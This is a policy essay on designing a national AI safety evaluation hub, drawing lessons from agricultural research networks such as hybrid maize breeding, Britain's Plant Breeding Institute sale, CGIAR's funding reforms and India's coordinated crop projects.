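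A trial would be a better start than a national service. Congress could ask for 200 volunteer counties and randomly choose 100 to receive an agent for three years. The trial would cost 15 million dollars a year. Researchers could then compare how many firms in each group used AI, and how many had bought something useless or suffered a serious error. The government could also use advisers that firms already know. NIST, the standards institute that houses the American AI testing centre, also oversees the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which by 2025 had centres advising small manufacturers in every state.

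### From a finding to a changed hospital practice

The example institute could begin with one finding. Suppose a university partner finds that AI summaries of notes written in Tamil and English leave out a recorded allergy 4 per cent of the time. If the software copies the allergy line word for word, instead of letting the model rephrase it, the omission rate falls to 0.5 per cent. Thirty district hospitals in the region use the software.

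Two kinds of staff would carry the finding to them. Each evaluation partner would use its core money to employ a specialist who spends half her time on research and half on users' questions. The hub would also have five liaison officers among its 60 staff, each of whom knows one group of users well. Their work on the allergy problem might go like this:

| Step | Who does it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
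| Repeat the test at three other hospitals | A different partner | The fault or the remedy doesn't appear there |
| Send examples to the software company | The hub | No corrected version, or date for one, within 30 days |
| Try the new setting at one district hospital for six weeks | The specialist and the hospital's nurses | Nurses switch it off or find new errors |
| Visit 15 hospitals and brief two people at each | A liaison officer | Their colleagues have not heard of the setting |
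| Check 100 summaries at every hospital after six months | A researcher from another partner | The setting is off, or it is on and allergies are still missing |

If the company makes the new setting the default in its next version, the visits may be unnecessary. Otherwise the liaison officer should brief both the person who controls the records software and a senior nurse whom others ask for advice. Adoption is easier in a hospital than in a Malawian village because one administrator can change the setting for everybody. The hub could also follow Knapp's example and pay for any staff time the first hospital loses.

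The hub should choose at random which 15 hospitals to visit first, and send the other 15 only a written notice until it visits them six months later. Suppose that by then nine of the hospitals visited first and three of the others have changed the setting. If all 30 hospitals write similar numbers of notes, allergies will be missing from 1.9 per cent of summaries in the first group and 3.3 per cent in the second. The hub could then show a finance minister what the visits had achieved, which most extension services have never been able to do.

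The average of 1.9 per cent alone might make the remedy look weak, but the check would also record each hospital's setting, and so show that nine hospitals were at 0.5 per cent and six still at 4. The liaison officer should ask those six why. Perhaps the setting makes summaries too long to fit on the screen, in which case the hospitals have a good reason to refuse it and the laboratory has more work to do.

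At the hub's average cost, the five liaison officers would cost about 1.3 million dollars a year. In the earlier comparison of research problems, the expected loss from errors in patients' notes was 100 million dollars a year, of which research could prevent 10 million. If this remedy prevented all of that 10 million with full adoption, the officers would pay for themselves by raising adoption across the country by 13 percentage points. They should visit when they have something to tell people or when a hospital asks, and use email for simple notices. The Kenyan evaluators similarly recommended visiting more farmers less often and using radio and print for part of the work.

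Officers would also bring problems back. A nurse might mention that the software sometimes mixes up the notes of patients with the same name. The officer would add this to the list of problems that the hub circulates before each half-yearly meeting, along with the number of hospitals that had reported it. Within a month of the meeting, the specialist would get back to the nurse to say who had taken on the problem, or why nobody had, because people who report a fault and hear nothing are unlikely to report the next one.

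## Working with companies and startup laboratories

Public plant breeders need companies to multiply the seed of new varieties and sell it to farmers. Companies can also become their competitors, and have taken over nearly all maize breeding in the United States. A hub for AI safety will need startups for similar reasons, and four of the example institute's 12 partners are startups. A startup has investors and other customers, so its contract has to settle several issues that a university's contract can mostly leave out.

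### Hybrid maize

To make a hybrid, a breeder first fertilises maize plants with their own pollen for several generations. This produces uniform but weak inbred lines. Crossing two unrelated lines restores vigour. The geneticist George Shull proposed selling such crosses in 1909, but the weak parent plants yielded too little seed. In 1918 Donald Jones, of the Connecticut experiment station, suggested crossing two hybrids instead, so that the seed would grow on a strong plant. Hybrids began to spread rapidly in the mid-1930s and covered 95 per cent of the maize land in the US Corn Belt 15 years later, according to Dhillon and Malhi's *Maize Breeding in India*.

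Most seed firms of the time were small family businesses that could not afford research and relied on public breeders. Fitzgerald describes how, in Illinois, the state experiment station worked on the theory of maize breeding while the Funk Brothers Seed Company worked on production. The company also urged farmers to switch to hybrids while the university was still teaching them older ways to improve their maize. *Pioneer Turns 100* (Jenkins, 2026) credits Henry Wallace, who in 1926 founded the firm that became Pioneer, with getting hybrid maize to farmers, though he did not invent it.

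Companies then began to breed their own parent lines. *The Seed Industry in U.S. Agriculture*, from the USDA Economic Research Service, shows that their share of American spending on maize breeding rose from 40 per cent in 1960 to 62 per cent in 1984. Public spending, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled over the same years, so companies overtook the public breeders before any cut in public spending. But by 1994 only 35 of the country's 545 maize breeders worked in the public sector. A source quoted in DTN's *Publicly Funded Plant Breeding Provides Invaluable Research* (2023) says that the major public programmes have "dried up".

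Companies concentrated on crops whose seed farmers had to buy every year. In 1994 a third of all private plant breeders worked on maize and fewer than 4 per cent on wheat, where the public sector still employed most of the breeders. Public maize scientists moved to work that no single company would pay for, such as a project that tests maize in 16 states to link its genes to its performance. Companies can use the results in their own breeding.

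India's coordinated maize project began releasing hybrids in 1961, but they spread less than expected, partly because the parent lines performed poorly and there was no seed industry. The government set up a National Seeds Corporation in 1963, but the problems continued. The project turned to composites, mixed populations whose seed farmers can save. Between 1967 and 1986, India released 45 composites and only nine hybrids. The project returned to hybrids in the late 1980s, when private seed companies were emerging, and India released 30 hybrids between 1987 and 2003. An AI safety hub could make the same mistake by paying a university to build a testing tool when no company is ready to maintain it and answer hospitals' calls.

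### Trials, rights and contracts

The simplest of the standard arrangements between public networks and companies is to let companies enter public trials. The Indian maize project tests public and private varieties at 32 centres in five zones, according to the ICAR-Indian Institute of Maize Research. A company can enter a hybrid without handing over the parent lines, which are its main trade secret. Farm Progress' *How universities, seed companies jointly drive crop progress* reports that in the United States, Corteva, which now owns Pioneer, enters university-run trials and also helps to fund university research. A university might hesitate to embarrass a company that pays for its research, so it is safer if each entrant pays the same fee whatever the result.

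Plant variety rights give a breeder the exclusive right to sell seed of a new variety, typically for 15 to 25 years. Other breeders can usually still use the variety as a parent, which a patent often prevents. These rights let breeders earn money from crops whose seed farmers could otherwise copy freely. The private share of American soybean research rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 24 per cent in 1984, and the USDA Economic Research Service partly attributes this rise to a 1970 law that created such rights.

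A material transfer agreement sets out what a laboratory may do with seed it receives from another. Members of an international seed treaty adopted a standard version in 2006. Under it, a company that sells a variety bred from shared material must pay 0.77 per cent of those sales into a common fund if it stops others from using the variety for research and breeding. Since 1986, American federal laboratories have been able to contribute staff and equipment, but not cash, to projects with companies under joint research agreements. The company can get first refusal on an exclusive licence to the resulting inventions.

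### The sale of the Plant Breeding Institute

Britain sold its best public breeding programme, the Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge. The institute's varieties made up 92 per cent of the country's winter wheat seed sales in 1985. *The rise and fall of public sector plant breeding in the United Kingdom* (Thirtle, Bottomley and colleagues, 1998) estimates that its wheat and barley alone returned 14 to 25 per cent a year on the institute's whole budget. The institute also earned royalties, because Britain had introduced plant variety rights in 1964. By 1986 its varieties brought in £5.76 million a year after marketing costs, and breeding them cost £2.8 million.

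The government argued that private owners would make fuller use of the breeders' expertise. According to Hansard (1987), it offered buyers the Cambridge site and the breeding programmes for wheat, barley, potatoes and field beans. Molecular genetics and the other plant science stayed public and were to move to Norwich. This divided an institute that American science officials admired for keeping molecular biologists and breeders together.

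Unilever bought the breeding programmes and the public body that marketed their seed for £66 million. It then hired 25 biotechnologists to replace the scientists who had stayed in the public sector. The sale also unintentionally expanded the public side, because the charity regulator ruled that the institute was legally a charitable trust. The government therefore had to give £38.85 million of the price to the institute's governing body, which spent it on the Norwich laboratory and 25 more scientists. By 1989 the charity was funding itself from the proceeds of the sale and no longer received its regular government grant, according to Hansard (1989).

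The sale did not end wheat breeding or plant science. Thirtle and colleagues conclude that the institute's past success was not a strong argument against selling it, because variety rights had made breeding profitable. Their data can't show whether private ownership was better for farmers, because the figures end in 1995, eight years after the sale, and the study found that spending on breeding had its greatest effect on farm yields about 15 years later. The institute's varieties still had 64 per cent of the wheat seed market in 1995, largely because of work done under public ownership.

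The results were worse for British agricultural research as a whole. The government had moved money away from research close to the market and expected industry to take it over. *On the Organisation of Agricultural Research in Great Britain, 1945-1994* (Thirtle, Palladino and Piesse, 1997) found that industry had not done so. Wheat breeding survived because it earned royalties. A hub that hands work to a startup should therefore ask who will pay for it once the hub stops.

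The government had also asked for a buyer committed to breeding for British farms. But Unilever put the business up for sale again in 1998, saying it needed access to a global plant science company's research, according to Farmers Weekly's *Unilever to sell PBI Cambridge* (1998). Monsanto bought it, and in 2004 sold the wheat breeding to the French firm RAGT. A buyer's commitments give little protection unless they also bind later buyers.

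### What a startup should do

Startups are best suited to work that resembles a product, such as building reliable testing software, attacking a model's safeguards, or quickly testing a system that came out last week. A university may have the ideas but rarely has engineers who can keep a tool running for five years. Startups are a poor choice for maintaining the shared test questions or rerunning old tests every six months, since nobody but the hub would pay for that. They should also have no vote on what the institute recommends, because they may sell competing products. In India's crop trials, seed companies can enter their varieties, but the project's centres plant them.

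Britain's institute buys such work in separate contracts. It paid the London firm Faculty £298,630 for a few months' work on how attackers might get past safeguards (DSIT, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024). The American startup Gray Swan won a £440,000 contract to build unpublished hacking puzzles and tests of how easily attackers can manipulate AI agents (Stotles, *AISI DSIT Offensive Cyber Capability and Agent Safeguards Measurement*). The institute also set up a fund for outside evaluations because it wanted many more tests than its own staff could write, and the contract to run the fund was worth £2.3 million (Contracts Finder, 2025). Short contracts like these suit a hub with enough technical staff to specify the work and check it.

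India has paired a company with a public institute. AI Spectrum India lists the company Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad as joint builders of Anvil, the penetration-testing tool that IndiaAI is funding. If the company dropped the project, people at the institute would still know how the tool works.

### Who owns the tools and the data

IndiaAI's terms for its stress-testing call are fairly generous on ownership. The grantee keeps the intellectual property, and government bodies get a free licence for non-commercial use. But another clause lets IndiaAI take over the property without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty". Suppose a startup's tool is worth 5 million dollars and an investor sees a 5 per cent chance of a takeover. The expected loss is 250,000 dollars, about twice the largest grant on offer. A hub that needs such a power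 for emergencies should list the emergencies and promise fair compensation.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has hired a consortium to assess whether AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The non-profit FAR.AI leads the consortium, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Another member, SecureBio (2026), had earlier won a contract for similar work from the American government's testing centre. The tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training their models on them, but it also means outside scientists can't check them.

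A hub could let the startup own and sell the software, as long as the hub and its partners can use it free. But the hub should own the secret questions and the results, because a startup that owned the questions could charge a developer to practise on them. Patients' notes and other data from users should stay with the hospitals, and the startup should not train its own products on them.

### Confidential access to models

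Developers give the hub access to unreleased models under agreements that probably restrict who else can see them. Startups are harder to accommodate than universities because they may work for a rival developer or plan to build a competing product. Like the other partners, a startup should normally just send its test to the hub. Any of its staff who have to see the model should do so at the hub, under their own names, and should not work for rival developers for six months afterwards.

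The startup also has secrets to protect. It could let the hub use its tool over the internet without sharing the code, just as a seed company can enter a hybrid in a trial without handing over the parent lines. But the hub then couldn't check how the tool scores answers, and it would lose the tool if the service closed.

### If a startup fails or somebody buys it

IndiaAI's terms say that equipment bought mainly with the grant reverts to IndiaAI if the grantee ceases to exist. Since the grant can't be spent on computers, there may be little equipment to return. The valuable things are the code and the knowledge of how to run it, but the terms don't require the startup to deposit a working copy of the code or instructions for running it. Software buyers often solve this with escrow, in which an independent firm holds the code and releases it to the customer if the supplier closes. The hub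 should have someone from another partner install the tool from the deposited copy once a year to check that people outside the startup can run it.

The sale of a partner company can cause more trouble than its failure. In February 2025, FedScoop reported that the American institute had chosen Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, as its first authorised outside evaluator. The two would design tests together, and developers could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government (Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*). Four months later Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49 per cent of Scale for 14.3 billion dollars. Scale's interim chief executive said that Meta would get no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta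 Deal* (2025).

Some of Meta's competitors were not reassured. Google had planned to spend about 200 million dollars with Scale in 2025 but pulled back, according to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* by the investment research firm Sacra. Governments seem to have worried less. South Korea's AI safety institute signed a cooperation agreement with Scale in October 2025 (Scale AI (2025)), and the Pentagon awarded Scale a 500-million-dollar contract in May 2026. The Pentagon contract is for sorting data and helping with decisions, however, where a link to Meta matters less than it does in testing Meta's rivals.

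India's 51 per cent ownership rule would not have prevented this, because a foreign developer could own the other 49 per cent of a partner. The rule applies to applicants, and the published summaries of the partner call mention no check on later sales.

### When a startup must stand aside

Scale had a conflict of interest before the sale, since Meta had been its customer since 2019. A hub can't simply exclude every startup with such clients, because the people who are good at testing AI models are also the people developers want to hire. It can keep them away from particular tests. In the example institute, a startup would stand aside from any test of a developer that

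- owns shares in it or has an option to buy them
- provided more than 5 per cent of its revenue in either of the past two years
- shares an investor with it, if that investor sits on both boards.

The same rule should cover tests of the developer's main rivals, since a startup could please a client by judging a competitor harshly. The hub therefore needs at least two partners that can run each test. It should also collect any testing fee from the developer and choose the laboratory. If developers choose their testers and decide which results to share, as in the American arrangement with Scale, testers have a reason to be lenient and the government may see mostly good results.

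### A contract for one startup

Suppose one of the four startups has 15 staff and earns 3.5 million dollars a year. The institute pays 1.5 million of that, and a developer pays 0.3 million for unrelated work, which is above the 5 per cent limit. The main terms might be these, with a researcher or engineer costing 200,000 dollars a year:

| Subject | Term | Yearly cost to the startup |
|---|---|---|
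| Software | The startup owns it; the hub, its partners and public hospitals use it free | $120,000 in lost sales to eight hospitals |
| Questions and results | The hub owns them | $67,000, a third of a researcher's year, to write separate questions for paying clients |
| Unreleased models | Access only at the hub, then six months off work for rival developers | $50,000 in travel and lost working time |
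| Closure | Code and instructions in escrow, updated every quarter | $20,000, about 22 days of an engineer's time |
| Sale | 60 days' notice; the hub may leave; the other terms bind the new owner | Nothing in most years, but a lower price if a developer wants to buy |
| Conflicts | The startup stands aside from tests of its client and the client's main rivals | $20,000 in profit on $100,000 of work that goes to another partner |

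These terms would cost the startup about 277,000 dollars a year in total. If it would otherwise make a 20 per cent profit on the institute's 1.5 million dollars, the terms would use up nearly all of that 300,000 dollars, and a sensible founder would refuse to sign. Dropping the developer as a client would not help, because at the same profit rate the startup would lose 60,000 dollars a year in profit to save 20,000.

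The free licence for hospitals is the most expensive term and has the least to do with honest testing. The hub could pay the startup 120,000 dollars a year for it and keep the other terms. Paying all four startups would cost 480,000 dollars, or 2 per cent of the partners' money. If the hub had a working copy in escrow and the right to leave after a sale, it could also offer a startup three years of core funding instead of one, which would make the remaining terms easier to accept.

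## Keeping the network together

A good contract can hold the partners in a new network to a common plan for three years, but over decades they find other funders and appoint directors who never agreed to it. CGIAR, the network of international agricultural centres, has had this problem for more than fifty years. It has reorganised repeatedly, yet most of its money is still tied to particular projects or centres.

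### Independent centres and a light secretariat

In 1971, 11 donors gave 15 million dollars to four centres. CGIAR decided by consensus, and its donors, centres and scientific advisers were all independent, according to Selçuk Özgediz's official history of its first 40 years. McCalla (2014), in *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?*, admires this design because it attracted aid money without letting aid officials choose the research or hire the scientists. He is well informed but hardly neutral, since he chaired CGIAR's scientific committee from 1988 to 1994 and the board of CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre, from 2001 to 2006.

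The secretariat could be small because donors attached few conditions to their money. In the early years more than 80 per cent of it was unrestricted, so the centres could decide how to spend it. The World Bank also acted as "donor of last resort" and paid for the parts of approved programmes that other donors had neglected. A centre could therefore get its full budget even when its work was important but unfashionable, so the scientific committee's priorities had a real effect on what was funded.

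The table shows how this changed. The figures up to 2010 come from McCalla and Özgediz, and the later ones come from the network's financial reports, including CGIAR (2022). None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Centres | Yearly funding (millions of dollars) | Restricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4 | 15 | Under 20% |
| 1976 | 11 | 63 | Under 20% |
| 1992 | 18 | 251 | 36% |
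| 2000 | 16 | 330 | 50% |
| 2006 | 15 | 450 | 58% |
| 2010 | 15 | 650 | 66% |
| 2021 | 15 | 839 | 69% outside the common pool |
| 2023 | 15 | 870 | 65% outside the common pool |

The last two rows use a more generous measure, because the pool includes some money that donors have earmarked for a particular research programme.

By the mid-1980s the centres were interfering with each other's work. Small national programmes in eastern and southern Africa complained that one centre after another demanded attention for its own crop. Three centres worked on African rice. The chairman of the group proposed that centres in southern Africa work through a regional organisation, but the centres objected strongly, and a task force asked them to cooperate better instead.

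The next chairman preferred to expand the network and proposed adding ten existing institutes, which he expected to bring in money for forests and the environment. Five new centres eventually joined, but the extra money didn't arrive. For 1992 the centres needed 332 million dollars, but donors pledged 251 million.

In 1993 the donors asked the scientific committee for ways to restructure the network, and one of the committee's options would have cut the number of centres from 18 to ten. But a new chairman was planning a fund-raising drive and did not want a public argument about closures. He persuaded the donors to put the proposals aside, and the committee shredded all but three copies of them.

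The World Bank then offered an extra 20 million dollars if other donors contributed two dollars of new money for each of the bank's. To help reach that total, centres and donors could relabel existing special projects as part of the approved programme. The bank also stopped filling funding gaps and began adding its money to what other donors had chosen to fund. McCalla thinks these changes did lasting damage because the network's programme became the sum of what 18 centres had each decided to do.

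### The maize and rice merger

IRRI, the rice centre in the Philippines, and CIMMYT came close to merging in the early 2000s. The head of IRRI and McCalla, who chaired CIMMYT's board, first discussed it in 2001. Both centres were considering leaving CGIAR, which was giving them less unrestricted money and requiring more paperwork. Together they might have been large enough to survive without it.

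In 2003 CIMMYT and IRRI asked the Rockefeller Foundation to lead a review, which recommended a single board as a first step towards full integration. CIMMYT's board agreed. But by January 2005 IRRI's board had several new members, and it refused. The centres settled for cooperating in three areas and sharing one board member. One donor was annoyed enough to cut its unrestricted funding to both.

Other centres had been following the negotiations between the maize and rice centres. The two forestry centres had held merger talks of their own, and two dryland centres cancelled a joint board meeting when the larger deal failed. McCalla believes that a merger of the maize and rice centres would have led to others, leaving 12 centres. He also thinks the negotiators should have consulted the donors before the decisive board meeting, so that IRRI's board would have known how much the donors wanted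 a merger.

### A fund with three windows

In 2008 the donors agreed to separate the people who did the research from the people who paid for it. The centres formed a Consortium with its own board and chief executive, and the donors formed a Fund at the World Bank. Money was to go to about 15 large research programmes under performance contracts instead of to individual centres.

The original plan gave the Fund two "windows". Donors could pay into the first for the whole portfolio or into the second for a named programme. Many donors still wanted to choose a centre, so the Fund opened a third window that passed their money on to the centre they chose. The Fund's council had no say over how the centre used that money. Donors could also continue to pay centres directly, outside the Fund.

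All 15 centres kept their boards and headquarters, and each new programme needed its own managers. McCalla suggested a motto for the network: "Old structures never die, they are just added to." He doubted that the Consortium could enforce its contracts, because the centres were separate legal bodies in different countries and had not given up any obvious powers.

### One CGIAR

A more ambitious reform followed in November 2019, when the donors unanimously endorsed "One CGIAR". CGIAR (2020) set out the details. Eight to ten people would form a common board and hold two-thirds of the votes on every centre's board. A three-person executive team would run the network and consolidate the centres into a few operating units. Donors would put at least 50 per cent of all funding into the common pool by the end of 2022, and 70 per cent by the end of the 2022–24 plan. They would also commit money for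 several years at a time and aim to double total investment from its 2018 level.

Wijnand van Ijssel, who sat on one of the reform's advisory groups, argued for the reform in an article that CGIAR republished. Only about a quarter of the network's roughly 850 million dollars went through the pool. The rest was spread over 2,500 projects, an average of around 255,000 dollars a year each. He pointed out that the 15 centres together had no more money than a single leading university or research institute, yet competed with each other and duplicated work.

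The network missed both funding targets. The pooled share of funding was 31 per cent in both 2021 and 2022, according to CGIAR's *Our Finances*, and rose to 35 per cent in 2023 (CGIAR's financial report for that year). For 2024, the cautious version of the budget by CGIAR (2024) included 308 million dollars in new pooled contributions. That would have been 70 per cent of the total only if all funding had fallen to 440 million dollars, about half its 2023 level. Much of the work was also not visible to the network's central management. The main report on 2024 by CGIAR (2025) covered only about 40 per cent of the portfolio by value, because it left out projects that the research centres ran directly for donors.

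The boards of 12 centres did not approve a legal integration agreement until February 2023. The agreement required an independent review of the new governance that same year. The *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023), by the consulting firm Morrow Sodali, concluded that the reform had not achieved its aims.

One practical reason was the workload of the seven people who sat on the central board and all 12 centre boards. If each centre board met for two days twice a year, each of the seven would spend 48 days a year on those meetings before doing anything for the network as a whole. Morrow Sodali also surveyed 145 donors, board members and staff, whose average agreement that the arrangement was fit for purpose was −0.34 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents valued the assembly in which centres could discuss shared problems, but it had been inactive for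 four years. By December 2023 the centres and donors had all agreed to act on the recommendations, according to CGIAR's *Update on the implementation of the Integrated Governance Arrangements* (2024).

### The position after the aid cuts

In 2025 the United States closed its foreign aid agency, and several European governments also cut aid. That December, CGIAR (2025) budgeted 221 million dollars of pooled money for 2026, down from 344 million for 2025 and 383 million for 2024. In November, donors had paid or formally committed only about two-fifths of the new pooled money expected for 2026, so the multi-year commitments promised in 2019 were still mostly missing.

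The budget also allows an estimate of the pooled share for 2026. The network charges 2 per cent on restricted contributions to help pay for its central services, and it expected this to raise 9.7 million dollars, which implies about 485 million dollars of restricted money. New pooled contributions of 202 million dollars would then be 29 per cent of the total, or slightly less, since some grants are exempt from the charge. That would put the pooled share back below its 2021 level.

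The network can decide even less together than this suggests. Donors were expected to earmark 46 per cent of the new pooled money. That would leave about 104 million dollars for the portfolio as a whole, or 15 per cent of all the money the network and its centres would receive.

Central costs have been harder to cut than research. Compared with the 2025 budget, the pooled budget for research programmes fell by 39 per cent, while the budget for the central organisation, its governance and its evaluators (excluding its own projects) fell by 27 per cent. A board or an internal auditor costs much the same whether the network is large or small. Restricted money has not kept individual centres financially safe either. Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT's *Finances* reports that this joint organisation of two centres had revenue of 177 million dollars in 2025 and did 188 million dollars of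 work.

On 15 June 2026 the network changed its board again. The board now consists of 12 chairs of centre boards and six independent members, according to CGIAR. This roughly reverses the arrangement under One CGIAR, which had put central board members on the centres' boards. CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026) says the donors expect the chairs to act in the interests of the whole partnership. That may be difficult when the board has to divide a shrinking budget among the chairs' own centres. The donors also had to urge the Landscape Alliance, which the two forestry centres had formed, to take up its seat.

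### Why the reforms fell short

McCalla's main explanation is that the centres were independent, so nobody in the network could order two of them to merge. The two livestock centres in Africa did combine in 1994, but only after several years of reviews, working groups and task forces had built agreement on both sides. Donors forced a centre in The Hague to close in 2004 by withholding money, which left so much bitterness that McCalla thought it had made later mergers harder.

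Independence explains why so many centres have survived. The donors' preferences better explain the growth of restricted money, because the centres would have preferred unrestricted money, which left them freer. A minister can show taxpayers a named project in a named country, whereas a contribution to a pool is hard to trace to any result. The donors' behaviour supports this explanation. They asked for the third window, and after 2019 they missed pooling targets that they had unanimously endorsed. In April 2025 CGIAR set up a working group to find out what made the pool unattractive to them.

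These two causes reinforce each other. A centre with 200 projects of its own has little to lose by ignoring headquarters, and donors who see this happening have little reason to pay into the pool. Van Ijssel similarly blamed scattered funding for the centres' reluctance to give up independence.

Repeated reorganisation has probably made things worse. McCalla describes seven attempts at system-wide change between 1988 and 2011, many begun by a new chairman and most ending with another committee or programme. The central board has had four names since 2020, according to CGIAR's own page. Each change takes up senior scientists' time and gives donors a reason to wait and see. But the network kept redesigning its headquarters partly because it could neither merge the centres nor get the donors to pool their money.

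Research networks also face a tension between scale and local fit that reorganising cannot remove. CGIAR's gene banks hold about 700,000 samples of seeds and other plant material, and it makes sense for one programme to sequence their DNA, but adapting sorghum to a dry district needs people who know the district. In 2003 a review recommended that ICRISAT, the dryland crops centre in India, move its headquarters and most of its programme to Africa. There were scientific reasons for the move, but India and other developing countries objected, and the donors appointed two more task forces. If both sides of such arguments are right about different kinds of work, a network will keep alternating between central control and local independence. CGIAR's history roughly fits this theory, although the theory is vague enough to fit many histories.

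On the evidence, donors' preferences best explain the funding, and the centres' independence explains the failed mergers. Neither prevented good research. Özgediz writes that the yearly benefits of rice research in Asia alone equal everything donors had spent on CGIAR in four decades, about 11 billion dollars. The harms of fragmentation are narrower: duplicated work, time spent raising money and reporting to many donors, and problems neglected because no single donor wants to take them on. A national hub should look for these harms and not worry too much about an untidy structure.

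### Who would control a unified network

Some of the strongest objections to One CGIAR came from the countries it was meant to serve. A more unified network gives more power to whoever controls the centre, and in CGIAR that is mostly the donors. Of the 24 voting members listed at the June 2026 council meeting, 14 were wealthy Western governments or the European Commission. India had its own seat, and five other members each represented a whole developing region. The countries of sub-Saharan Africa shared one seat, though the African Development Bank also had one.

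Morrow Sodali found a strong perception that donors in the global north had driven the reform and imposed it from above. Countries that host the centres' headquarters, and often provide land and staff, felt that nobody had listened to them. The network's board had already asked outsiders to look into its relations with national partners. The CGIAR High-level Advisory Panel's *On Improving One CGIAR’s Strategic Engagement with Partners* (2023) pointed out that China, India, Brazil and South Africa now have large research programmes, so dividing the world into donors and recipients makes less sense than it did in 1971. The panel wanted these countries to have a structured role in decisions. It also noted that nobody had acted on some recommendations from a 2017 review of partnerships.

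A common headquarters could weaken national partners. A national breeding programme that works with both the maize and the rice centres can currently turn to one if the other is unhelpful. A single country office would save the programme many meetings but remove that choice.

The objection is less convincing as a defence of restricted funding. When a donor pays a centre for a named project, they can settle the terms without consulting any developing country. A pool at least requires donors to make some decisions together, in a council where India and Nigeria can speak. So the better remedy is probably to keep the pool and give national partners more votes over it.

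A national AI safety hub would face a similar objection if its board consisted of ministry officials and large companies. Universities would reasonably suspect that "coordination" meant doing the ministry's work. The example institute's 12 partners could elect a third of the board from among themselves, but not vote on their own funding. Another third could be patients, courts or other users. CGIAR's experience suggests settling these rules before asking partners to give anything up.

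### Two agencies move to Kansas City

A government can damage a hub's ability to hold a network together without changing any rules. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved most of the staff of two research agencies from Washington to the Kansas City area. The agencies were the Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food, and NIFA, which distributes formula funding and competitive grants to universities. Officials said the move would save money and bring the agencies closer to farmers.

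The department gave employees about a month to decide. By the July deadline, 145 of the 395 it had told to move had agreed, and the rest had refused or not replied. The acting White House chief of staff publicly welcomed the departures as a way to shrink the government, which strengthened the suspicion that this was the purpose of the move.

Congress's auditors later found that after the move the Economic Research Service published fewer major reports and NIFA took longer to process grants. Within about two years, both agencies had hired enough people to regain most of their former size. But many of the new employees had little experience of the agency, and grants officers who have worked with the same universities for many years know things that are not in the files. For the universities, the move meant slower payments and unfamiliar contacts, even though the formula and the law had not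 changed.

In July 2025 the department announced a much larger move. It planned to keep no more than 2,000 of its roughly 4,600 employees in the Washington area and send the rest to five regional hubs, one of them in Kansas City. It also planned to close its large research centre at Beltsville, Maryland, over several years. If staff refused at the 2019 rate, the department would lose about 1,650 of the 2,600 people it planned to move. The refusal rate could be lower, since employees would have more cities to choose from, or higher if they expected further cuts.

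The same thing could easily happen by accident in AI safety. An institute's most valuable people are the few dozen who know how to test an unreleased model and whom developers trust with access. They can find better-paid work in a week. Before announcing that the hub will move to a different city, a minister should ask them in confidence whether they would move, and then estimate the cost of replacing those who wouldn't.

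### India's 82 projects

India's network has a strong hub and has never had CGIAR's difficulty with donors. Its problem has been a build-up of overlapping projects. It grew from a single maize project in 1957 to 82 coordinated projects and looser "network projects", each added for a sensible purpose. Some cover individual crops, while others cover weeds, irrigation, long-term use of fertiliser, dryland farming and whole farming systems, so an experiment on fertilising irrigated rice could plausibly belong to four of them.

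The projects meet separately, so overlaps between them are harder to notice than overlaps within one project. The rice scientists who found two nearly identical trials in 2022, for example, were attending the same meeting. Ending a project is harder than starting one, because its coordinator, dozens of centres and their universities would lose money and standing. ICAR has merged some projects, including separate pulse projects that it regrouped by growing season.

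Partners do much of the extra work this growth creates. Suppose a state university hosts centres for 30 projects, and each project requires a four-day annual meeting and ten days of report writing a year. The university's scientists then spend 420 working days a year, or nearly two person-years, on meetings and reports. Each project's coordinator asks for only 14 of those days, so none of them sees the total.

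Unfilled posts weaken the network further. Parliamentary committees have repeatedly complained about vacancies at ICAR and the agricultural universities. A typical centre has only a few scientists, each from a different discipline, so when the plant pathologist retires, the centre may stop recording diseases. The university hires the staff, and a state government that is short of money can leave the post empty even when ICAR would pay most of the salary. Because the centre stays on the project's list, the network looks larger than it is.

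Voluntary centres add useful sites at almost no cost to ICAR, but in the rice trials they returned much less of their data than funded centres did. So a coordinator who counts them as full members will also overestimate what the network can do.

A young network can avoid much of this by requiring each new programme to replace an old one, or at least requiring its proposers to state which existing programme it was taken from and why that one could not do the work. India's AI safety network has only 13 projects so far, and the government has yet to set up its hub. Adopting such a rule would be much easier now than when the network has 82 projects.

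### Early signs for the example institute

CGIAR's restricted share rose by one or two percentage points a year, too slowly to alarm anyone in any one year. A hub can notice such a change earlier if it calculates a few figures the same way every six months. The table shows how four such figures might look for the example institute after one year and after three. The limits in the last column are matters of judgement, and the institute should adjust them once it has some experience.

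| Sign | Calculation | Year 1 | Year 3 | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled share of money | Money free for the common plan ÷ all safety research money in the network | 40 ÷ 44 = 91% | 34 ÷ 52 = 65% | Below 75% |
| Unfilled posts | Posts empty for over three months ÷ all funded posts | 6 ÷ 120 = 5% | 18 ÷ 120 = 15% | Above 10% |
| Late data | Sets of test results late or missing ÷ sets due in the year | 3 ÷ 60 = 5% | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% | Above 10% |
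| Projects outside the plan | Partners' safety projects not in the common plan ÷ all their safety projects | 3 ÷ 30 = 10% | 18 ÷ 45 = 40% | Above 25% |

#### Money and projects

In the first year, the government gives the institute 40 million dollars without conditions, and partners raise another 4 million elsewhere for safety research. By the third year, the government still provides 40 million but has tied 6 million of it to a deepfake detector, and partners raise 12 million from companies and foundations, not counting startups' ordinary sales. Total funding has risen by 18 per cent, from 44 million to 52 million, but the money that the network can direct has fallen by 15 per cent, from 40 million to 34 million.

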